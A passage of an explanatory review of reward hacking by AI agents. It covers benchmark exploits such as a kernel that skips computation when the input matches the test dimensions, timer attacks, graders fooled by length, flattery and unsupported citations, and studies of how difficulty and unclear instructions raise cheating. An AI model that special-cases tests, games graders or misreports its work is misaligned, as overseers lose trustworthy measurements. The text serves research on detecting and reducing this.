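The largest group, the submissions that lowered precision, is the most doubtful, because this is a normal way to speed up a program and the benchmark allows it if the results stay accurate enough. That justification doesn't apply to replacing the clock function. Without the precision cases, the rate would be about 8 percent. The submissions also weren't independent, because in each round the agents could build on accepted solutions from the previous one.

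*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an especially clear example of deliberate gaming as opposed to error. One KernelBench task is to compute ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. All the test inputs are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a program that checks whether the input has the exact dimensions of the test, 4,096 by 393,216, and if so returns it without computing anything. For any other dimensions, the program runs a real ReLU kernel. On the test, it was measured as 374 times faster than PyTorch. The researchers call the shortcut deliberate because the condition matches the test exactly and the model evidently could write the honest version.

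Another GPT-5.5 kernel computed a variance as $E[X^2] - E[X]^2$. The formula is mathematically correct, but subtracting two nearly equal numbers magnifies rounding errors. The kernel passed on the standard inputs and failed when the researchers made the inputs three times larger or a hundred times smaller. Zhang and colleagues treat this as an ordinary error because the problem is well known to programmers and nothing in the code was specific to the test.

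In three other tasks, it is less clear whether the shortcut counts as cheating. Their formulas always give zero, so a program that returns zeros without calculating anything is correct for every input, and no additional test can catch it. Such a program can appear up to 200 times faster. The researchers removed these tasks because the fault was in the benchmark.

With stricter checks, GPT-5.5's average speed-up over PyTorch fell from 1.43 to 0.88, which means its kernels were slower on average. Cheating does not explain most of this drop, because the stricter version also makes the PyTorch baseline faster by turning on a hardware feature that users can enable with one line of code. On tasks that combine several operations, this change alone lowered the speed-up from 1.67 to 0.88, and the new input tests lowered it only slightly further, to 0.85.

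The input tests exposed failures most often on the simplest tasks. At least one of seven models had a kernel that passed with the standard inputs but failed with altered ones on 26 of the 100 tasks with a single operation, 7 of the 100 with several, and 2 of the 50 that involve a whole neural network. These failures include honest errors, but one would expect the opposite trend if larger tasks always offered more shortcuts. For example, a kernel can pass a ReLU test on positive numbers by returning the input unchanged, but that hardly ever works for an entire network.

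Attacks on the timer work on tasks of any size, because all tasks share the same timer. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) collected 15 publicly reported strategies for cheating on KernelBench, and 11 of them target the timing or the correctness check rather than the particular problem. In *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues found similar exploits in live kernel competitions with public evaluation code, where some submissions passed the checks with physically impossible speeds.

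Hiding the test inputs helps against shortcuts like the ReLU one. Zhang and colleagues found four more hacks among the 453 fast kernels that had survived their stricter checks. When they removed the inputs and dimensions from the prompt and asked for new kernels, none of the four hacks worked. However, hiding the dimensions also blocks a legitimate optimization, since a kernel written for a known size can be faster. To guard against attacks on the timer, *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs the kernel inside a complete AI framework and keeps the clock in a separate process that the kernel can't reach.

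*SOL-ExecBench* adds a check that doesn't require anyone to know the exploit. It estimates the shortest time the hardware could possibly need:

$$T_{\text{SOL}} = \max\left(\frac{\text{arithmetic operations}}{\text{operations per second}},\ \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{bytes per second}}\right).$$

One of its kernels has to move about 126 megabytes, which takes at least 0.016 milliseconds on a chip that moves 8 terabytes per second. The arithmetic takes at least 0.06 milliseconds, so that is the estimated minimum, and any faster time warrants investigation. The check can flag honest work, because the estimate uses only the dimensions of the data and ignores regularities that a program might exploit. It can also miss cheating that keeps the reported time above the minimum, such as when an agent keeps half of its work out of the timed measurement.

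## How are graders of writing and research reports fooled?

Essays, medical advice and summaries are open tasks even when the answer is only a paragraph long, which helps to separate the effect of openness from that of length. No physical limit, such as a chip's top speed, would expose an impossible score on these tasks. Their graders are mostly language models that imitate human preferences or apply a rubric. In several experiments from 2026, training against such graders raised the score while independent judges found the answers getting worse. Each answer was a single reply to one question, so the problem can occur without a long task.

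### How a preference becomes a number

A reward model is a language model that predicts which of two replies a person would prefer. Developers build and use it as follows:

1. A language model writes two replies to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one.
2. The developer trains a second model to give each reply a number, its reward, so that the preferred replies tend to get the higher ones.
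3. The first model then learns by reinforcement to write replies with high rewards. A simpler alternative, called best-of-$n$, is to generate $n$ replies and keep the one with the highest reward.

The usual formula for the second step gives the chance that reply $a$ beats reply $b$ as

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}},$$

where $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the rewards. A difference of 1 corresponds to winning 73 percent of the time.

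People who compare two replies record which one they prefer, but not why. Suppose that when two replies are otherwise equal, people pick the more flattering one 55 percent of the time. The reward that best fits these choices includes a bonus for flattery of $\ln(0.55/0.45) \approx 0.2$. This bonus has little effect on any one comparison, but training can add flattery to every reply. Replies can also get similar bonuses for length, a confident tone, tidy headings and a display of references. If the bonuses add up, these five features together raise the reward as much as a real improvement that wins 73 percent of comparisons, and they take much less skill to produce.

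A reward model can learn to reward a feature that people don't value for its own sake. If careful answers in the training data tend to be longer, the model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality, and it may keep rewarding length when the extra text is padding.

Such biases are stronger in some graders than in others. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions, controlling for differences in content and citations. Length had no significant effect on researchers' choices. When language models judged the same pairs, two general-purpose models, Gemma and Qwen, strongly favored longer answers, while Skywork, a model trained specifically to judge, barely favored them.

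### Goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a small bonus of this kind that had a large unintended effect. After the company launched GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175 percent more common in ChatGPT's replies. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose, produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin", making the word nearly 80 times as frequent per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's replies.

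The instructions for the Nerdy personality called for playful language, which partly explains this. But OpenAI also compared replies to the same training problems with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2 percent of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage nerdiness was higher on average for replies with those words. When training compares replies to the same problem, even a slight advantage like this makes the rewarded wording more common with each round.

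Mentions of goblins also rose by nearly the same proportion in replies written without the Nerdy instructions. Developers often reuse a model's replies as examples for later training, and OpenAI found many mentions of creatures in the examples for GPT-5.5. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes a stopgap instruction in the coding tool Codex that bans mentions of goblins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons unless they are clearly relevant.

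Mentions of goblins are harmless and easy to count. If a grader gives undeserved credit for sounding certain, that habit could spread in the same way and be much harder to notice.

### A curve that rises and then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic measurement of what happens under heavy optimization. Human ratings were too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of replies with it and trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on those labels. They then optimized against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

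The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose, peaked and fell. For best-of-$n$, it followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's behavior has moved from where it started, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, for example, the gold score reaches its maximum of 1 at $d = 2$, drops to 0.75 at $d = 3$ and is back to zero at $d = 4$. Best-of-$n$ moves along this curve slowly, since going from 1,000 replies to 60,000 only raises $d$ from 2.4 to 3.2. Reinforcement learning has a slightly different formula, $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\ln d)$, and can move much further from the starting point.

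Larger proxies trained on more data gave better gold scores. Gao and colleagues also found almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores whether the model being trained had 1.2 or 6 billion parameters, which suggests that the larger model did not exploit the proxy much more.

Later work has made the role of data more precise. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive that with $M$ human comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the achievable improvement grows roughly as

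$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}.$$

Increasing the number of comparisons from a thousand to a million therefore roughly doubles the divergence that the data can support, but raises the improvement by only about 41 percent. Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons fit the formula well. Collecting more preferences is a slow way to make a reward model safe to optimize. Many developers have turned to rubrics instead, but the same rise and fall has appeared with rubrics.

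### Buying back a missed decision

A rubric for the message "My baby has a fever" might require the answer to say when to seek emergency care, to ask the baby's age and to mention fluids. An LLM judge receives the message, the answer and the list, and decides for each criterion $i$ whether the answer meets it ($s_i = 1$) or not ($s_i = 0$). A program then computes the weighted share

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

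Criteria for things to avoid can have negative weights. People can read a score built from weighted criteria line by line, unlike the single number from a reward model, but minor points can make up for missing a major one. With ten equally weighted criteria, an answer that gets the emergency decision right and covers four other points scores 0.5, while one that gets it wrong but covers eight others scores 0.8.

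*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows that models learn to make this trade. The researchers trained the small model Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured its "coverage" and "appropriateness". Coverage is its score on detailed rubrics like those used in training. Appropriateness is its score on physician-written criteria not used in training, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rather than a doctor, graded the answers on both measures.

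| Model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on the sum of separate criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| The same, with answers 42 percent shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Trained on the same criteria, in groups where all must hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Trained on the same criteria, with one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |

The model trained on the sum answered the message about the baby with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the referral should not be buried in text. Length alone doesn't explain the decline, because shorter answers did hardly any better. Changing how the criteria combine, without rewriting any of them, recovered a third or more of the loss. This is good evidence that adding them up does harm, although most of the loss remained.

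The researchers could see the incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers and recording how the reward changed. Naming one more relevant item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Paraphrasing an answer changes the score by about a point, so leaving out the key recommendation was barely penalized.

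The results for creative and practical writing were the opposite. Appropriateness rose by 16 points, and two judges working without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model. The paper doesn't establish why, but the results show that training on an open task with a summed rubric doesn't always lead to bad outcomes.

### Is the judge wrong, or the rubric?

A model can exploit a judge that misreads its rubric, or a rubric that leaves out something important. To separate these two problems, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, a panel of three leading models checked whether the answers deserved credit on the criteria for which they had just begun to earn it.

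With the weak judge, the share of new credits on medical questions that all three panel members rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent. The undeserved credits fell into three groups of similar size:

- The answer met only part of a requirement, such as one of two conditions.
- The answer implied something that the criterion required it to state.
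- The answer touched on the right topic without making the required claim.

The strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes as the weak one, only about a seventh as many.

Using a stronger judge didn't solve the other problem. After training with that judge, the panel preferred the trained model's medical answers to the untrained model's on 85.8 percent of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4 percent when it didn't. On seven-point scales, completeness improved by 1.07 points, while factual correctness dropped by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

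Mahmoud and colleagues explain the results by what the rubrics reward. About 90 percent of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and under 9 percent was for being correct or avoiding a fault. Someone writing a rubric can easily list ten facts that a good answer should include, but can't list every way an answer could mislead. The explanation fits the results, though they didn't test it by training on rubrics with more penalties.

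Two other studies describe the kinds of answers that fool graders. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that answers late in training consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists. On hard medical questions, GPT-4o-mini's score for these answers climbed to 72 percent, while the score from a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined. A constant difference in strictness could explain why Sonnet's scores were lower, but not why they fell while GPT-4o-mini's rose. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes trained models that gained credit by asserting that their answers were correct or met the rubric. At one stage, all eight answers to a prompt received full marks in 41.2 percent of groups, so the scores in those groups gave the model no information about which answer was better.

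### Do finer rubrics help?

*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) tested judges on sections of scientific papers. The researchers removed a section, such as the introduction, had GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 4.8 write a replacement, and asked the same two models to judge. When asked only which version was better, the judges chose the model's over the published one 63.5 to 84.6 percent of the time. When they used a detailed rubric generated for each paper, they scored the model's section higher every time.

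The rubrics listed the claims, methods and results that a section should convey, so they favored an introduction that summarized the whole paper over one that left things out on purpose. The researchers then had a language model revise the instructions for writing rubrics until published sections scored higher than generated ones. The revised rubrics rewarded sections for being selective and concise, and they also scored human sections higher on papers that weren't used in the revision. This method assumes that the published sections were better, which is plausible for carefully selected papers.

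Training a 27-billion-parameter model on the revised rubrics seems to have improved its writing. In a blind test on sections written for their own papers, the researchers preferred the trained model's version to the untrained model's by 16 to 2. But the model may also have learned to fit the rubrics somewhat. On a scale where the human-written section scores 10, it rose from 8.1 to 11.3 on the first set of rubrics it trained on, and only from 8.4 to 9.6 on a set it never trained on.

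More detail in a rubric therefore doesn't reliably help, and it can hurt if the details reward coverage. Who writes the rubric also matters. *Rubricon* (2026) reports that even its best machine-written rubrics had an average correlation of only 0.428 with expert ones. Expert criteria worked better in *Autorubric* (2026), where training on about seven per prompt raised the average score from 0.756 to 0.795 and made answers a third shorter. But that run lasted only 50 steps, and in Yang's medical run the stronger judge's score was also still rising at step 50. Rubric scores also don't measure whether the answers improved in other ways.

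Yang and colleagues made the rubric less predictable instead of finer-grained. At each training step, they ignored a random subset of the criteria, so a template that satisfied one criterion would not always earn credit. Ignoring about half of the criteria raised the average score given by the stronger judge late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 percent in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 percent in science. Scores still fell from their peaks, but by less.

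### Citations that don't support the claim

A research report with fifty links looks well supported. A grader can quickly check that the links open and that the pages are on the right topic, but checking whether each page supports the sentence that cites it takes much longer. *DeepTRACE* (2025) defines citation accuracy as the share of citations that support their sentences.

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) applied all three checks to reports by 14 models. For the leading models, at least 94 percent of links worked and at least 80 percent of the pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39 to 77 percent of the claims. When the researchers allowed more searching by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the supported share fell from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4, although over 92 percent of links still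 worked and led to relevant pages. A grader that checked only links and relevance would have passed nearly every GPT-5.4 citation at the higher limit, even though about five in six claims lacked support.

This is one of the few experiments that vary the length of the work while keeping the type of task the same, so it is useful evidence that an already weak check gets worse as the work gets longer. The size of the drop is less certain, because the software assigned each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage. It may have counted a source as failing to support sentences it was never meant to support. If heavily researched reports contain longer passages, that alone would produce some of the decline.

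Other measurements vary with the system tested and with how strictly each study defines support. *ReportBench* (2025) found that 79 percent of cited statements in reports by OpenAI's Deep Research matched their source, compared with 73 percent in reports by Google's. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations that three open-weight models made to real papers when answering biomedical questions. The cited paper fully supported the claim in 37.4 percent of cases, partly supported it in 46.7 percent, and was the wrong paper in the remaining 15.9 percent.

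This evidence doesn't show whether models cite badly because it earns them a reward or because they lose track of which page said what. But some preference data does create that incentive. *Search Arena* (2025) estimated that irrelevant citations increased users' preference for an answer almost as much as supporting ones did, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29. A reward model trained on such choices would learn to favor citations almost regardless of what they support.

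In the data that Hou and colleagues studied, more careful readers, the researchers who could open the sources, preferred fewer citations drawn from a wider range of works. The LLM judges, which couldn't open the sources, favored variety even more strongly. A model could score well with such judges by spreading its citations over more papers, whether or not it had read them properly.

### Does agreement with experts survive training?

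LLM judges can agree well with experts on ordinary outputs. *iRULER* (2026) compared a judge's essay scores with those of two experienced graders. Agreement was 0.88 with a rubric and 0.76 without one, where 1 is perfect agreement. In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025), a judge's quality scores for research reports differed from experts' by an average of 0.72 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The panel used by Mahmoud and colleagues agreed with medical and science experts about as well as human graders agree with each other.

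Such figures can overstate how useful a judge is for training. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four replies to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among replies to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from recognizing that some prompts get poor replies from everyone. Picking the reply with the highest score achieved 21 percent of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought. Algorithms like GRPO also compare replies to the same prompt, so the lower correlation matters more for them. GPT-5 gave identical scores to two-thirds of the pairs of replies, which was part of the problem. In a separate test on pairs of replies, asking it directly which was better raised the share of the possible improvement from 21 to 61 percent.

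Training also changes the replies that the judge grades. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9 percent of medical criteria, which many developers would consider good enough. By the end, though, the whole panel rejected most of the new credit it gave. GPT-OSS-120B started at 92.1 percent, and its error rate on new credits didn't grow. On an outside medical benchmark, the model trained with the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its improvement, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving to the end.

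So a strong judge can still agree with other graders after a model is trained to maximize its scores, at least when that model has 7 billion parameters. It is less clear whether this would hold for a much more capable model. With the weak judge, models of 14 and 32 billion parameters produced about the same rise in undeserved credit as the 7-billion one. But the panel members are language models too, so an answer that exploits a weakness they share with the training judge would look like an honest success.

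Combining several judges during training makes it harder to exploit the quirks of any one of them, but the method matters. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found that a plain average did no better than the best individual judge. Giving more weight to confident judges and leaving out answers on which the judges strongly disagreed did better than any individual judge on a medical and a science benchmark. Neither step helps when all the judges confidently apply the same incomplete rubric.

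## Is it length, openness or difficulty that matters?

Tasks can be short and open, like the medical questions whose answers fooled rubric graders, or long and closed, like some formal proofs. Most real projects are long, open and hard, so a high rate of cheating on them doesn't show which of the three is responsible. The best evidence is for difficulty, meaning that agents cheat more when honest work is unlikely to pass. Unclear instructions can have an equally large effect. The evidence on length is the weakest, mainly because the existing experiments change something else at the same time as length.

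### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A task is difficult for an agent if the agent's honest attempts have a low chance $p$ of passing. Difficulty depends on the agent as well as the task, so the same task gets easier as models improve.

| Cause to isolate | What to vary | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Steps in an honest solution | Chance that honest work passes, instructions, share of requirements tested, ease of each exploit |
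| Openness | What the instructions leave unsaid | The work itself, tests, files and tools |
| Difficulty | Chance that honest work passes | Steps, instructions, tests, ease of each exploit |

Length and difficulty are the hardest to separate. Honest work passes less often on longer tasks because every added step can fail. If steps succeed independently, keeping $p$ at 50 percent requires each step to succeed 93.3 percent of the time in a 10-step task and 99.3 percent in a 100-step one. A longer task of equal difficulty therefore needs easier steps. An experimenter who adds steps without making them easier measures the combined effect of length and difficulty. Developers face that combined effect in practice, but they can't tell from it whether length or difficulty causes the cheating.

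An experiment that separates the effects of length, openness and difficulty also has to keep the ease of the exploit constant. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted exploits in text games and found that agents used the exploits less when they were harder to carry out.

### Research tasks against narrow ones

*Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 38 tasks, all with the same limits of 40 turns and one hour. The models reward hacked without being prompted to in 30.5 percent of attempts at research-pipeline tasks, but in only 2.9 percent of attempts at narrowly specified ones.

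The paper reports a total of 105 hacks but not the number of attempts in each group. One attempt per model and task would make 340 attempts on the 20 research tasks and 306 on the 18 narrow ones. Some of these attempts must be missing, because hack rates of 30.5 percent on the research tasks and 2.9 percent on the narrow ones would give 104 and 9 hacks, or 113 in total. The figures fit if there were 96 hacks in 315 research attempts and 9 in 306 narrow ones, which would mean that 25 research attempts are missing. The research rate would be 28 percent if none of those 25 had involved cheating and 36 percent if all of them had, so it would be far above the narrow rate in either case.

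It is harder to say that openness caused the gap, because the two groups also differed in how easy it was to cheat. In one of the most frequently hacked research tasks, the agent had to train a text classifier, and its program could import a file containing the test labels. The goal was clear, since the score was accuracy. In another of these tasks, the agent had to certify a model and wrote the evaluation itself. Cheating on the narrow tasks generally meant writing a program that exploited a fixed test, for example by saving the result of an untimed warm-up run and returning it during the timed run.

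The tasks also differed in difficulty. For four of the research tasks, the paper lists a passing score well above the score of its own honest solution. The certification task required 0.75, while the honest solution scored about 0.5. Another task required the agent to show an advantage of 0.3 over rival methods when a fair comparison showed none. An agent that did these four tasks properly would probably fail. By contrast, many of the narrow tasks, such as speeding up a Fourier transform or a text search, have well-known honest solutions.

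The grouping is also loose, because five of the 20 research tasks, including one to sort 20 million numbers faster, closely resemble the narrow ones. If agents cheated on those five as rarely as on the narrow tasks, their cheating rate on the other fifteen would be around 40 percent, so the loose grouping probably makes the gap look smaller than it is.

The comparison shows that high hacking rates don't require long episodes. In a sample of the runs with hacks, the median length was eight recorded steps. But the comparison is a weak estimate of the effect of openness because too much else varied, which is also the problem with METR's 43-fold difference between two collections of tasks.

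### The same problems with clearer instructions

The benchmark *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025; revised May 2026) comes closer to holding length constant. It gave coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems and ten minutes for each. The agents could read and edit the visible tests. Nine problems turned out to be ambiguous, either because the grader accepted only one of several right answers or because a test contradicted the problem statement.

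| Agent | Hard-coded answers on 145 clear problems | Hard-coded answers on 9 ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0 | 2 |

Taken together, that is 0.9 percent on the clear problems and 33 percent on the ambiguous ones. Nine problems is a very small sample, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance. However, ambiguity also made the problems harder to pass. When the grader arbitrarily accepts only one of several right answers, an agent can hardly pass without copying the expected output. Replacing one right answer with another is also less serious than passing off a wrong answer as right.

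*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tests openness more cleanly. It takes 103 contest problems, each solved by a single function, and 349 bug-fixing tasks in larger software projects, and changes their tests to contradict the written descriptions. In one version, the tests require a function to return 3 for an input where it should return 2. In another, they require both results. A model can pass only by violating the description, so every pass counts as cheating.

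On the contest problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time with loosely worded instructions and 1 percent of the time when the instructions told it to stop and explain if a test was wrong. OpenAI's o3 went from over 85 percent to 33 percent with the same change. The problems, tests and length were the same, and the wording made no significant difference to scores on the original, solvable problems. So not telling the models what to do about a bad test was enough to produce a very high rate of cheating.

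The loosest instructions explicitly asked the model to pass all tests, so a model that wrote a special case was following one of two conflicting instructions. Some of the 92 percent is therefore better attributed to a bad specification than to cheating. Stricter instructions also reduced cheating less on the bug-fixing tasks. On the contradictory ones, GPT-5 cheated 66 percent of the time with looser instructions and 54 percent with strict ones, while Claude Opus 4.1 cheated 55 percent of the time with looser instructions and 50 percent with strict ones.

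### When honest work can't pass

ImpossibleBench is the extreme case of difficulty, because its tasks cannot be passed honestly. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* reports that four newer models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, cheated on 78 to 100 percent of the ImpossibleBench tasks but on at most 2 percent of the *EvilGenie* problems. The obvious difference is that honest work can pass on *EvilGenie*, although the two benchmarks also give different instructions.

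A model can cheat less often overall just because it solves more problems, without becoming more honest. Suppose a model never cheats on problems it can solve and cheats on 5 percent of the rest. If it solves 40 percent of the benchmark, it cheats on 3 percent of all problems. If a later version solves 90 percent, it cheats on only 0.5 percent, even though it is just as likely to cheat on a problem it can't solve. Gabor and colleagues found that reward hacking generally fell as models solved more of the problems, most clearly among Anthropic's reasoning models, but they say they can't rule out that it has moved to harder tasks. On the impossible tasks, which even a more skilled model can't pass honestly, Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, though newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

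Impossible goals have a similar effect outside programming. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built eight settings, five of which involve no coding. In one, the model is a sales agent on the last day of the quarter, $45,000 short of its quota. Its emails contain one valid sale, worth about $30,000, and several invalid ones, such as a sale that belongs to a colleague, so it can reach the quota only by recording an invalid sale. This setting had one of the three highest average rates of cheating.

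Models cheat less when they have an acceptable way to fail. When Zhong and colleagues let models hand a faulty bug-fixing task to a human, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory version fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, but Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models that they could skip an impossible item, the rate of made-up summaries of the missing article fell below 3 percent for every model except Grok 4, where it was 7 percent. An honest pass was still impossible, so difficulty seems to matter partly because agents treat failure as unacceptable.

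Among the impossible tasks, models cheated less on harder problems. Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more often on impossible versions of bug-fixing tasks when the original tasks were easier. In Nishimura-Gasparian's study, easy contest problems with one wrong test were among the three settings with the highest cheating rates, while hard ones were not. This is likely because the cheat requires skill. A model that special-cases the wrong test must still pass all the others, and on a hard problem it often can't. Difficulty can therefore make the exploit harder to carry out, but it also encourages cheating by making honest work less likely to pass. Only the first effect applies to impossible tasks, because honest work can't pass them at any difficulty.

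Planted exploits make it possible to raise the difficulty of the task while leaving the exploit as easy as before. In Roth's games, the agent could open files, one of which contained the solution, and could also exploit a planted bug. The researchers then made three of the games harder, in five levels:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, they added disks. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so going from three disks to five lengthens it from 7 moves to 31.
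- In the 15-puzzle, where the player slides numbered tiles into order, they shuffled the tiles more, which usually makes the solution longer.
- In Wordle, where the player guesses a hidden word, they allowed fewer guesses, which makes the game shorter.

For most models and games, agents used the exploits more at each higher difficulty level. Wordle is the most informative case because its harder levels are shorter. The paper's example from Wordle suggests that the trend holds there, and if it does, extra length can't be the cause. But the evidence is limited to ten games for each combination of model, game and level. Agents may also have used some exploits by accident. The bug in the Tower of Hanoi lets a player put a larger disk on a smaller one, and a confused agent is more likely to do that when there are more disks.

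*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* also found more cheating on harder tasks, in a set of 89 command-line tasks with the solution and tests planted in a folder. But it ranks the tasks' difficulty by the average time models took, so its harder tasks are also its longer ones.

Difficulty matters in training as well. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that models trained on easier coding problems learned to hack more slowly and ended up doing it less. The researchers doubled the training from 400 to 800 steps to check whether the hacking was only delayed, but the hacking rate hardly changed. These results fit the earlier arithmetic on long tasks, in which the algorithm reinforces more cheats when honest successes are rare.

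### More time on the same task

A few experiments lengthen the attempt without changing the task. Across the models Zhong and colleagues tested, allowing several submissions instead of one raised cheating on the contradictory bug-fixing tasks from 33 to 38 percent. It also raised the pass rate on the solvable versions from 80 to 83 percent, so the extra tries increased honest success about as much as cheating.

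Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues varied how long models could reason before acting. For the Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the budget rose from 2,480 tokens to 16,000. All six models in the comparison exploited their tasks more overall at the high reasoning level than at the low one, but the margins of error overlap for three of them, and each model exploited at least one task less. The two Claude models cheated at least as much with no reasoning as with either budget. The extra reasoning therefore had a small and uneven effect, and none of the eight settings is a long project.

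Roth and colleagues came closest to varying length alone. They had agents play ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory of the earlier games. Each new game was about as hard as the last, and a solution file was available throughout. Agents often played several games before they first opened the file, and then opened it in nearly every later game. Roth and colleagues call this behavior addictive, but the agents may simply have reused the file's location from memory.

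Length may increase cheating by giving the agent time to find an exploit and reuse it. An agent that finds the exploitable file in game four and uses it from then on cheats in 70 percent of the games in a ten-game run and in none of the games in a three-game run. This experiment included only 20 runs for each of three models, and two other models never opened the file. Agents also find many exploits quickly. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, half of the first hacks came in the first quarter of the run, which leaves less cheating for later steps to add.

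The evidence from chains of tasks and large programs is less clear. In Thaman's five-step chains, agents cheated less when the tasks were simple than when they were demanding, so the number of steps can't be the only cause of cheating. The larger programs in *SpecBench* had fewer tests per line, so their results mix the effects of length and test coverage.

A comparison within ImpossibleBench may be the strongest hint that length matters. With a single altered test, GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the bug-fixing tasks but only 2.9 percent of the contest problems. Honest work can't pass in either group, so in that sense they are equally difficult. The agents had more tools in the bug-fixing tasks, but Gabor and colleagues note that GPT-5's rate on the contest problems stayed near zero even with tools. The remaining differences are the size of the software and how easily a model can see that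 a test is wrong. In a large project, a strange test may look like a deliberate requirement. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, justified one violation as compatibility with older versions, which may have been an honest misunderstanding.

### The four corners, with the evidence filled in

We can now add results to the earlier table of short and long tasks with closed and open goals, with separate columns for exploits, attempts and successes.

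| Task | Exploits that exist | Attempts | Undeserved passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, closed goal | Listing the trains passes all 1,000 train puzzles, whatever their difficulty | Codex hard-coded answers on 1 of 145 clear problems | 4 of 1,000 train puzzles for GPT-5, and 368 for GPT-5 nano |
| Short, open goal | **No count** | **No rate that separates attempts from poor answers** | With a weak judge, a panel rejected up to 65 percent of newly earned rubric credits |
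| Long, closed goal | For formal proofs, flaws in the statement or checker, which hardly depend on length | At most 1.4 percent of Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp episodes | At most 0.16 percent of the same episodes, but 34 of 71 formal problems for DeepMind's agents |
| Long, open goal | Agents found 12 in *SWE-Marathon* before its release | 13.8 percent of *SWE-Marathon* episodes, on 15 of its 20 tasks | None found in 1,300 *SWE-Marathon* episodes |

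The entries in a column can't be read as a trend, because each row has different models, graders and units. The row for long tasks with closed goals also doesn't show what would happen on a fully closed task, since the DeepMind agents had a flawed grader and the BrowseComp agents had access to the open web.

The two empty cells are both for short tasks with open goals. Researchers can count the ways to edit a test file, but it is much less clear how to count the ways to write a misleading paragraph, or how to tell an attempt to mislead from a poor answer. A larger gap is that no row compares the same agent on short and long tasks of equal difficulty with equally thorough tests.

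### An experiment on length alone

Thaman's linked tasks and Roth's planted files could be combined to fill that gap. The experiment might work as follows:

1. Build a large pool of small data-processing jobs that can run one after another. Measure how often the agent completes each one honestly when no exploit is available.
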